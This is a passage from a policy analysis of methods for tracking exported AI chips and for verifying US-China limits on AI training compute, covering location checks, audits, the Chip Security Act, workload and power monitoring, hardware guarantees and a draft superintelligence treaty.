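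More landmarks narrow the area. Suppose that the chip also answers a server in Bangkok, about 1,400 km from Singapore, within 10 ms. On the fibre assumption, it must be within 1,000 km of both cities, in an area around the Malay Peninsula and the Gulf of Thailand. That would show that the chip had not gone to China, but would not identify the building it was in.

The chip also has to be switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where a diverted chip may spend its first weeks. The result depends on the security of the chip's key and software, and of the landmark servers.

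### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, this means that a regulator can confirm the answer, the answer places the chip precisely enough, the method resists tampering, and the check can be run again. Timed messages and physical inspections did best. CSET found timed messages more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, and than inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail.

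Timed messages also cost less than visits for the same benefit. The advantage grows as companies deploy more chips, because checking another chip takes a few more messages, while checking another data centre may require another trip by an inspector. The messages would generate leads, which inspectors would investigate in person. CSET expects the whole system to have a "feasible but non-trivial" cost.

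False leads could be a serious problem. If a system tested a million chips a day and 0.1% answered late because of ordinary network faults, officials would get 1,000 alerts a day. They could ignore a chip until it had failed several times, but that would give a smuggler more time to move it. Avellar and Grunewald consider the budget and technology of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already inadequate for its existing checks. They doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would fully solve this.

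CSET recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and for reporting when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. If each seller were responsible only for its own transaction, nobody would have the whole history. The responsible organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET recommends that an outside operator certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, might lose a customer if it reported that customer's chips missing.

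CSET proposes letting each responsible company choose its own method at first. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that had worked best or continue to let companies choose. This seems sensible for a technology with little public test data, but companies might choose whichever method was cheapest, and BIS would have to compare results of very different quality.

CSET concludes that tracking would strengthen enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but thinks people debating it have paid too little attention to its limitations. A system that catches careless smugglers and slows others down could still be worth its cost, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that no chips have reached China.

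### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make some form of check on exported chips compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with existing techniques.

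The act would not necessarily require electronic tracking. The committee's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, assurances from companies, and location signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which to require. A written assurance would be cheap, but worth very little if the company giving it is diverting chips.

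Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that periodic audits may be predictable and that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, since New START's inspectors named the base they would visit only after landing, giving the host little time to prepare. However, the Commerce Department could order short-notice visits by regulation, without a change to the act. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter ones.

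Chip companies have disputed whether electronic tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reported that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account.

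The two positions can both be true. Nvidia could probably locate its recent chips when a willing customer runs the right software. But a legal requirement would also apply to other manufacturers and to customers who don't want to be found, and for them the check would have to be much more secure.

By 5 December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. It was one of three chip measures that congressional leaders planned to attach to the annual defence bill, whose House version had passed on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott supported them. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal, and leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a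 century, so the chip measures will very probably become law if they stay in the text. Negotiators could still change what the measures require.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this tracking. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as a free service, available as an open-source project, that lets customers see where their chips are, monitor their condition, and check their integrity cryptographically. The software estimates location from server-reported data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

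Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that the software covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counted across all manufacturers. The share should rise now that Nvidia requires the software for non-US neocloud firms. The requirement does not clearly apply to other foreign buyers, such as universities and government laboratories.

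An honest customer can use Fleet Intelligence to prove compliance in a BIS audit, but its value against a dishonest one is less clear. If a cloud company's chips stopped reporting, Nvidia could ask for an explanation and refuse further sales, but a company that had already sold its chips to a smuggler might not want to buy more.

Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with operations in Malaysia. He told Martin that the firm would adopt the software if it helped customers get approval, but he also complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Chinese buyers may be less willing, since Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features.

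### Visits to data centres

Inspectors can visit a site to check that a chip is there and read its serial number. American officials already make end-use checks, and Nvidia carries out its own "post-shipment verifications" at customers' sites, which it plans to continue. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits effective but expensive, and would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following a failed location check with a video inspection or a visit.

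Auditors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose that Nvidia shipped 10,000 chips to a data centre and that the operator has secretly sold 100 of them. An auditor chooses 300 serial numbers at random from the shipping records and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%, so the audit has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator had sold only ten chips, the chance of finding one missing would fall to about 26%.

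The auditor has to use the shipping records to identify missing chips, because the operator could leave them off its own list. A missing chip might have failed and gone back to the manufacturer rather than been smuggled, which the auditor could check against repair records.

BIS could not make enough visits to cover the whole trade. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, whom exporters could hire as a condition of sale. No such accreditation system exists yet. Because exporters would pay the auditors, BIS would need to repeat some of their inspections to keep them honest.

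Visits also require a right to enter the data centre. Nvidia's right comes from its relationship with the customer, and an auditor's would come from the terms of sale. The host government could still refuse a visit, as China's can with official end-use checks.

### Checks on remote customers

A customer can rent chips without owning or seeing them, so an operator has to check the customer instead of the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required this on a large scale only since its rule of 19 November 2026, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

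A cloud operator in Malaysia would start with a customer's registration documents and trace the customer's ownership to its ultimate parent company. It would then add up all the computing it supplies to customers with headquarters or parent companies in China. Suppose one such customer rents 500 H200 chips and another rents 300. At a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000 per chip, they use 8 million and 4.8 million TPP. Their combined 12.8 million exceeds BIS's limit of 12 million, so the operator's supplier would need a licence to send it more chips.

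The legal test is whether the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will exceed the limit. American export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot safely ignore obvious warnings. The test also applies after delivery. Morrison Foerster explain that an operator that later supplies more than the limit to such customers may need a licence even if it took no part in the original export.

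Operators will therefore have to repeat their checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company filings for hidden links to restricted firms, but they consider it a way to screen customers before a sale, not to monitor them continuously. A Chinese company might buy the customer a year later, or the customer might rent computing power to someone else.

Operators may also need to find out what customers do with the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or posts people see online. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's stated use with public evidence about its business. A Chinese online retailer could plausibly need a recommender system, but it might also use the same chips to train a general-purpose model, and operators could not tell from its line of business which it was doing.

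For H200s shipped to China, BIS gets some customers' names before the sale from the list of remote users that the January 2026 rule requires (Federal Register, 2026). In the Malaysian case, most of the information stays with the operator unless it or its supplier applies for a licence or BIS asks questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns foreign governments that if they tolerate evasion, the United States might restrict imports from their countries or tighten licensing for chips sent there. Malaysia could face these measures even though its government has not agreed to check Chinese companies.

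The legal basis is still open to dispute because the rule requires licences for moving chips, not for renting access to them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS directly control access to chips over a network. An operator could need a licence for the rental, and a customer could not argue that nothing had been exported. On 30 November Nvidia supported efforts in Congress to give the new rules a statutory basis. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

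### Who can see or dispute the results

Information from each check reaches the Commerce Department by a different route. The table shows each route and the simplest way for the checked company to challenge a mistake.

| Check | Route to the Commerce Department | How a company could challenge a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Timed messages, as CSET recommends | Chip → certified outside operator → BIS | Explain the network fault or admit an inspector |
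| Fleet Intelligence | Chip → customer's software and Nvidia's service → BIS, in an audit | Compare its own data with Nvidia's |
| Nvidia's site visits | Data centre → Nvidia → BIS, if Nvidia reports a problem | Show Nvidia the chips or the repair records |
| Official end-use checks | Data centre → American official → BIS | Give the official more evidence |
| Checks on remote customers | Renter → cloud company → exporter → BIS, if someone applies for a licence | Correct its ownership documents |

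A company knows what its own software reports, but BIS may combine those reports with intelligence or information from a competitor and need not disclose either. A renter may not know that its name has appeared in someone else's licence application.

Formal appeals are limited. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, and a company facing a civil penalty can request a hearing. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the general law under which American courts review agencies' decisions, so a foreign company would have difficulty persuading a judge to reconsider the evidence.

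The government of the country where the chips are has no right to the results either. Malaysia could set up its own landmark servers, but it would need the manufacturer's cooperation to get software that answers those servers and the public keys to verify the chips' signed replies. China would be able to check even less, because most of the chips in question are outside its territory and it could not see the American list of their expected locations or the location measurements.

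## Proposals for mutual verification of AI computing

American chip tracking gives China no way to check American data centres. An agreement that limited both countries would have to provide one, because neither government would restrict its own AI companies based only on the other's promise.

Suppose the two governments agreed that each country would declare any training run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in advance and let the other monitor it. The hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips could reach that threshold in 29 days. The agreement would constrain both countries and give each the right to inspect the other.

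Official talks are nowhere near an agreement to verify AI computing. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. That system would not require inspectors or a count of chips. Researchers have nevertheless worked out most of the steps that a verification agreement would require.

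### Declaring the data centres and chips

Each government would first declare its data centres to the other, including their addresses, operators, and the type and serial number of every chip. The serial numbers would go into a *chip registry*, a list that tracks each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make chips and because one training run can be split across several sites. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would have as many chips as the hypothetical data centre, so a rule that exempted small sites could leave many chips untracked.

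Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. For the millions of chips already in use, they would have to compare the owners' statements with sales records. American officials could get Nvidia's records easily, but they would have to take Huawei's production figures on trust unless China also opened its chip factories to inspectors.

A declaration would reveal where a country keeps its most valuable computers and how quickly it is adding more, as well as whether it is complying. Knowing the locations would help a rival plan sabotage or an air strike. Military sites would be the hardest to include. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it anyway.

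### Counting the chips

Inspectors would then visit a declared data centre and look for a random sample of the registered chips. They could leave cameras behind to show whether anyone removed chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin immediately, since they need no new technology. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven use inspectors at the site, four use checks built into the chips and three re-run computations.

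Visitors would also see how the operator had wired and cooled the machines, which might interest competitors. The host could cover some of this equipment under managed access, as chemical companies do. Remote location checks would reveal less, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

### Recording what the chips do

*Workload verification* means checking what computing a data centre did, whereas a chip count shows only how much it could have done in a month. The usual proposal is *compute accounting*, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors test the log. The inspectors then work out whether the computing time they could not confirm would be enough for a violation.

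In 30 days the invented data centre has 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 6.9 million. If inspectors confirmed that 90% of the hours went to serving customers, the other 720,000 would allow about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the limit. By using the unconfirmed hours every month, the operator could reach the limit in just under ten months. Ten such data centres working together could reach it in one month.

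In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a log like this for AI companies. They argue that the basic version would not withstand serious cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to show how a company divides its computing between research and customers. In their example, a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%, a change that would be obvious despite the error. The same error would be much too large for the sample agreement, because 6% of a million chips is 60,000, enough to complete a prohibited run in five days.

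The inspectors therefore need evidence that does not come from the operator's log. One source is a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues would tap the connections between chips, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" on the cable between the data centre and the outside world. This would need far fewer taps, but it would miss a training run in progress inside the building. The operator would eventually have to send the model or its answers out through the gateway, unless someone carried the model out on a disk. The gateway is a schematic design, so its performance is unknown.

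Copying all of a rival's data would be unacceptable if the inspectors could read it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that describes a complete system, explains how to avoid this problem. The tap calculates a *hash* of the data, a short string of characters that would change completely if anyone altered the data, and gives the inspectors only the hash. The operator keeps the data. If the inspectors ask for it months later, the operator cannot substitute a different version, because the hash would not match. Until then the inspectors learn very little, except perhaps when the site was busy.

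A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. If a model has a trillion parameters and the correction to each takes up two bytes, one full exchange of corrections is 16 trillion bits. This would take about 4.4 hours over a connection of one billion bits per second, and training normally requires many thousands of exchanges. The same connection could easily carry text to and from customers. This method reveals almost nothing about the operator's work, but it prevents the large declared runs that the sample agreement would allow. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would make this method less effective.

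### Measuring electricity

Inspectors could also measure a data centre's power use, because training models and running them for customers draw power in different patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods and reported that programs had recognised training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip data. But those tests took place under cooperative conditions, and as of April 2026 Ansari had found no systematic test against operators who disguised their work.

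*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, used an *anytime-valid* test, which lets inspectors check the results as often as they like without raising the risk of a false alarm above a chosen level. The test caught most disguised training runs within a day. With the most effective disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93% more computing. In the paper's hypothetical data centre, a 29-day run would then take 56 days, giving inspectors 27 more days of measurements in which to find it.

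This is among the most encouraging results for verification in 2026, because it shows that disguising a workload makes cheating less efficient. It doesn't rule out a better disguise, and a government with enough chips might accept the inefficiency. Researchers have also begun measuring individual chips instead of whole buildings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks an owner's declarations against the electric current a chip draws, and cites recordings from Nvidia H200s that include training hidden in ordinary customer service. Detailed power records could also expose a company's working patterns, such as when it starts a new project.

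### Re-running a sample

Network taps and power meters can show that a log is plausible. To test whether an entry is true, inspectors can have the computation rerun. For a declared training run, the operator would regularly save a copy of the partly trained model. Inspectors would choose two consecutive copies at random, and a separate computer would repeat the training from the earlier copy, using the declared data and code, to check that it produces the later one.

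The results will rarely be identical, because computers round numbers and thousands of chips may add them in a different order each time. The parties would need to fix the order or agree on a tolerance, but a generous tolerance would make cheating easier. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting data and code designed to fool such a test is an unsolved problem.

The sample can be small. Suppose an operator used 10% of the data centre's time for secret training and logged it as customer service. If inspectors re-ran 30 randomly chosen minutes of work, each from a single chip, they would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of finding at least one false entry. But if the operator had logged the chips as idle, there would be nothing to re-run, and the inspectors would need the taps or power meters to show that the chips had been working.

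Re-running a computation requires the model itself, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, and Harack and colleagues propose a similar "mutually verified" data centre, possibly on neutral ground. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead proposes keeping the model at the operator's site, in a sealed room with no outside connection, and releasing only an answer in an agreed format, such as "match" or "no match". The operator would probably prefer to keep the model on site, but a leak from the room could expose it to the rival.

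### Proofs without re-running

Cryptography may eventually replace some of these rooms. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains that in *privacy-preserving* computation, one party runs an agreed program on its private data. It then shows the other party the result and evidence that it used the right program and data, without revealing the data itself.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for verifying which language model generated a response. The company first commits to a particular model, for example with a hash. It can then produce a mathematical proof that this model generated a given response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

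This kind of proof covers *inference*, the use of a finished model, and doesn't show what other chips were doing. It would suit an agreement that stopped all large training. Inspectors would check that every chip was running a permitted model, and any other work would be a violation. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that the plan *AI 2040* would begin with this kind of check and add verified training later. Lui writes that verifying training is arguably harder but would let some training continue. The sample agreement permits declared training runs, so it needs to verify training from the start. Lui's warning against putting most of the effort into inference therefore seems right, at least if governments are more likely to accept a limit than a complete halt.

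### Attestation and flexible hardware guarantees

The chips could also produce evidence themselves. Many AI chips already have *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with validly signed software, and *confidential computing*, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. With these features, a chip can sign an attestation of which program it loaded. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. But security features that protect data from hackers may not withstand a government that owns the chip and has years to take it apart.

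*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEGs, are a more ambitious version. A small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that enter and leave the chip. It can count operations, save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. In some designs the chip stops working if anyone breaks the seal. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules by updating the processor's software.

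Ansari compares this with two alternatives. One would spread up to 10,000 security blocks across the AI chip, each able to stop the chip once it had used its permitted amount of computing. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The other would use the performance counters already in H100s. That would be the cheapest option, but engineers built the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, although breaking into it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the enclosure would slow the chip.

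Estimates of the timetable differ. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Much of the difference is the time companies would take to replace their old chips, which they wouldn't need to do with the version of FlexHEG that fits existing chips.

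### Evidence from employees

A government that planned to cheat would also need people to help it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of the main kinds of verification mechanism, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. These programmes would give staff a confidential channel for reporting only violations of the agreement, because an engineer who knows about a secret training run probably also knows many legitimate secrets.

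If 50 people know about the run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. But a government could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families, so the chance might be much lower. Inspectors could also interview employees and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid, but warn that governments could abuse it.

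### Investigating a mismatch

Sooner or later a re-run computation would fail to match the log. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that the mismatch alone would not reveal its cause. The operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in the chip's memory, or the checking software may have a bug. If inspectors tested a million jobs a day and one in 100,000 failed for innocent reasons, they would have ten mismatches to explain every day. Inspectors would soon destroy the agreement if they treated every mismatch as a violation, but dismissing them all would give a cheater an excuse.

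The parties would first need a trial period to learn how often honest operators fail. They would also have to agree on how to investigate a failure, which might begin with rerunning the job on a different machine. If the rerun also failed, the operator could supply the records from before and after the job, then let inspectors examine the hardware and interview the staff. Each step reveals more than the last, so an honest operator would want the investigation to stop as soon as it had cleared up the problem.

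The two governments could refer an unresolved case to a joint commission like those of the nuclear treaties. Baker and colleagues suggest that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a breach, which would stop a government from ending an investigation that was going badly. They are more cautious about hardware that can enforce the rules as well as check them, for example by switching off chips, and would require several parties to approve any such action.

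### Trusting a device that a rival designed

China would have good reason to distrust an American recorder in one of its data centres, since the device might secretly send model data to the United States or shut the site down in a crisis. The United States would worry that a Chinese device might report compliance whatever the chips were doing. Attestation has the same weakness. If Huawei both makes the chip and controls its signing key, Washington has little more reason to trust the chip's signature than Huawei's own word.

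Engineers from both countries could design the device together or publish the design so that anyone could look for flaws. Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend two open-source security chips, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as a starting point. But an open design does not show that the factory followed it, because the factory could add a hidden circuit that ordinary tests would not detect.

Inspectors could look for such a circuit by destroying a random sample of the devices. They would remove the layers of each chip one by one, photograph the wiring and compare it with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the unsolved research problems. Dismantling 50 out of 1,000 recorders would almost certainly expose at least one rigged device if the factory had rigged 100. The chance would fall to about 40% if it had rigged ten, and to 5% if it had rigged only one. Sampling therefore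 protects well against false reports, which would require many rigged devices, but poorly against theft, for which one leaking recorder in the right place might be enough.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding shared chips by having each government rely only on processors it had made itself. A simple optical part, which both sides could inspect, would split the light in a cable and send one copy to an American recorder and another to a Chinese one. Each recorder would calculate a hash, and a mismatch would show that something was wrong. Guards and sensors would prevent the foreign recorder from sending out anything except its hash.

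This replaces a difficult problem in chip design with a more familiar one in guarding buildings, which seems worthwhile for the next few years. It requires people from the rival country, or people that country trusts, to stay at the site. Ansari reaches a compatible conclusion about hardware, that no device can be completely tamper-proof against a government, but inspectors may only need to see afterwards that someone has tampered with it, as with the IAEA's seals. That may be enough because a government that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time.

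### Three designs and their readiness

The main designs combine these methods differently. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that are largely independent of one another:

1. security features in the AI chips
2. network taps
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

If each layer missed a violation 30% of the time, three independent layers would all miss it 2.7% of the time. The real figure would be higher because the layers share some weaknesses. A government that controls the building, the staff and the electricity supply could interfere with several layers at once.

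Harack and colleagues rely more on specialised verification hardware in the data centres that is connected to the mutually verified data centre for confidential tests. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that developers will be able to train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart are more willing to use people where the technology is not ready. For example, inspectors with cameras could do part of the work of a secure chip if the host gave them enough access.

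| Design | What could start soon | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, taps and sensors, which a state could probably evade until research advances |
| Harack and colleagues | Pooling resources for a shared project; sharing knowledge of AI risks | Rules on computing in data centres, which they consider unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort |
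| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Most technical methods, which need years of research |

According to all of the proposals, a determined government could evade the technical checks then available, but serious investment would probably change this. They differ mainly on what to do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart's interim approach is the most useful to a government that wants an agreement quickly, but it requires the host to give foreign inspectors extensive access to its most valuable sites.

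Developments in 2026 have improved the evidence without changing that judgement. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's overview dated 1 December, concludes that the technical tools are still not ready to deploy. It argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on. This is persuasive, because it is much easier for an inspector to tell that a chip is off than to tell what it is calculating. It also suggests that an early agreement would be expensive, since the same data centres serve customers.

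The field is still small. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on AI treaty verification in early 2026 with about 40 participants. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Companies are building equipment but do not know which rules it will have to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks governments and AI companies to say which claims matter most, because some tools can test only one claim.

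Cost estimates are rough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target for the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the invented data centre's chips cost $30,000 each, or $300 million in total, its owner would pay less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. The system is also meant to be deployable within weeks or months, using parts that companies already sell. These figures remain goals until someone installs a complete system in a working data centre.

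### A paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Most of these designs come from Western researchers, which limits what they can show about Chinese views. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has 12 Chinese and Western authors. It recommends turning broad goals into specific claims that can be checked. A claim such as "this data centre did not carry out a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in October" is specific enough to verify, unlike "develop AI responsibly".

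They discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In the sample agreement, inspectors and audits would provide oversight, FlashProve would provide proof, and network taps and the mutually verified data centre would be the infrastructure. A government could begin with oversight, which needs the least new technology, and add the others as they mature.

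Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. Such research might be easier to arrange than an agreement to limit AI. If Chinese engineers helped to design a recorder and spent a year trying to break it, their government would have more reason to accept it later. The paper is not a statement of Chinese policy, and its authors say that practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. But it shows that Chinese researchers are willing to discuss verification in detail, including methods that would apply to China.

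### The draft superintelligence treaty

The strictest detailed proposal is the draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects AI much more capable than humans to cause human extinction if built with current methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council and try to bring in every other country.

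The draft prohibits new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the sample agreement, and developers had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

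Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the speeds used for the invented data centre, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The rule would exempt small users but make a large secret run very slow, unless small users combined their chips.

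Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Occasional visits would not be enough, because the hypothetical data centre could carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than three days. Tamper-resistant features in the chips would later reduce the need for inspectors. The first task would be to tell whether chips were training new models or running existing ones.

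To find chips outside these facilities, the parties would combine sales records, intelligence, electricity data and whistleblower reports, and could demand challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The draft also supports separate verification by the United States and China, so neither would have to depend entirely on the other or on an international agency. If a country kept developing superintelligence, the members could impose sanctions and ultimately act to disrupt the work.

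The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Interviews and whistleblowers would be the main ways to check compliance with this restriction. These checks are probably the weakest part of the verification system. A researcher can work on an algorithm at home, without the electricity and cooling that chips need, and an inspector who asks about the work may learn the idea that the treaty is meant to contain.

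The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign. Its challenge inspections would also have to be fast. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited run in 29 days, and its owner could then load the chips, housed in about 125 servers, onto a few lorries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can keep inspectors outside a site for several days while they watch departing vehicles. At a suspected data centre, inspectors would need to be at the gates before the lorries left.

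## Which AI monitoring proposals are denial and which are verification

The draft superintelligence treaty would send inspectors to some states and refuse chips to others, so it is part verification and part denial. Several other proposals also combine the two, or rely on a method that could serve either purpose. The table applies the five questions to eight proposals, with China as the constrained state for the American measures.

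| Proposal | Is the checked party the constrained state? | Has the constrained state agreed? | Source of the power to check | Who gets the results | After a breach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory location checks on exported chips | No, mostly firms in other countries | No | American export law | US Commerce Department | Penalties, lost supplies | Denial |
| Customer checks for remote access | No, cloud companies | No | American export law | Cloud companies, and the Commerce Department on request | Penalties, lost supplies | Denial |
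| Satellite monitoring of data centres | Yes, from outside | Only if a treaty protects the satellites | None needed in space | The observing state | The observing state decides | Depends on what the images test |
| Chips that need a renewable licence from the seller's government | Usually not: the chip's owner | No | Exporter's law and terms of sale | Seller's government | The chip slows or stops | Denial |
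| Supplier club that shares chips among members | Members, yes | Members yes, outsiders no | Treaty for members, export law for outsiders | The club's agency and members | Lost supplies | Verification of members, denial to outsiders |
| Jointly run chip registry | Yes | Yes | Agreement | All parties | Joint inquiry | Verification |
| Agreed inspection of data centres | Yes | Yes | Agreement | Both governments | Dispute procedure, then possible withdrawal | Verification |
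| Draft superintelligence treaty | Parties, yes | Parties yes, outsiders no | Treaty, plus a claim of self-defence | The United States and China, in full | Sanctions, then possibly force | Verification of parties, denial to outsiders |

Agreed inspections are plainly verification, and mandatory location checks on exported chips are plainly denial. The other verdicts are less obvious.

### Customers, satellites and registries

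Cloud companies often have little choice about checking their remote customers, even though the checks look cooperative because the companies carry them out themselves. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of them, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, so Washington could order these operators to check their customers without asking the host governments. The catalogue relies on public information up to late 2024 and probably misses much of China's capacity, but it still suggests that American law could reach a large share of foreign computing.

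The same checks could support a treaty if the governments it limits agreed to impose them on their own cloud companies. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, two of which include such customer checks.

Whether satellite monitoring counts as denial or verification depends on what the images are used to check. Today an American picture of Huawei's Horinger site can only inform American policy, including export controls. If China had declared the site under a treaty, the United States could use the same picture to check the declaration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for both uses. Its parties would promise not to hide from each other's satellites, and the draft encourages them to cooperate in watching countries that had not joined.

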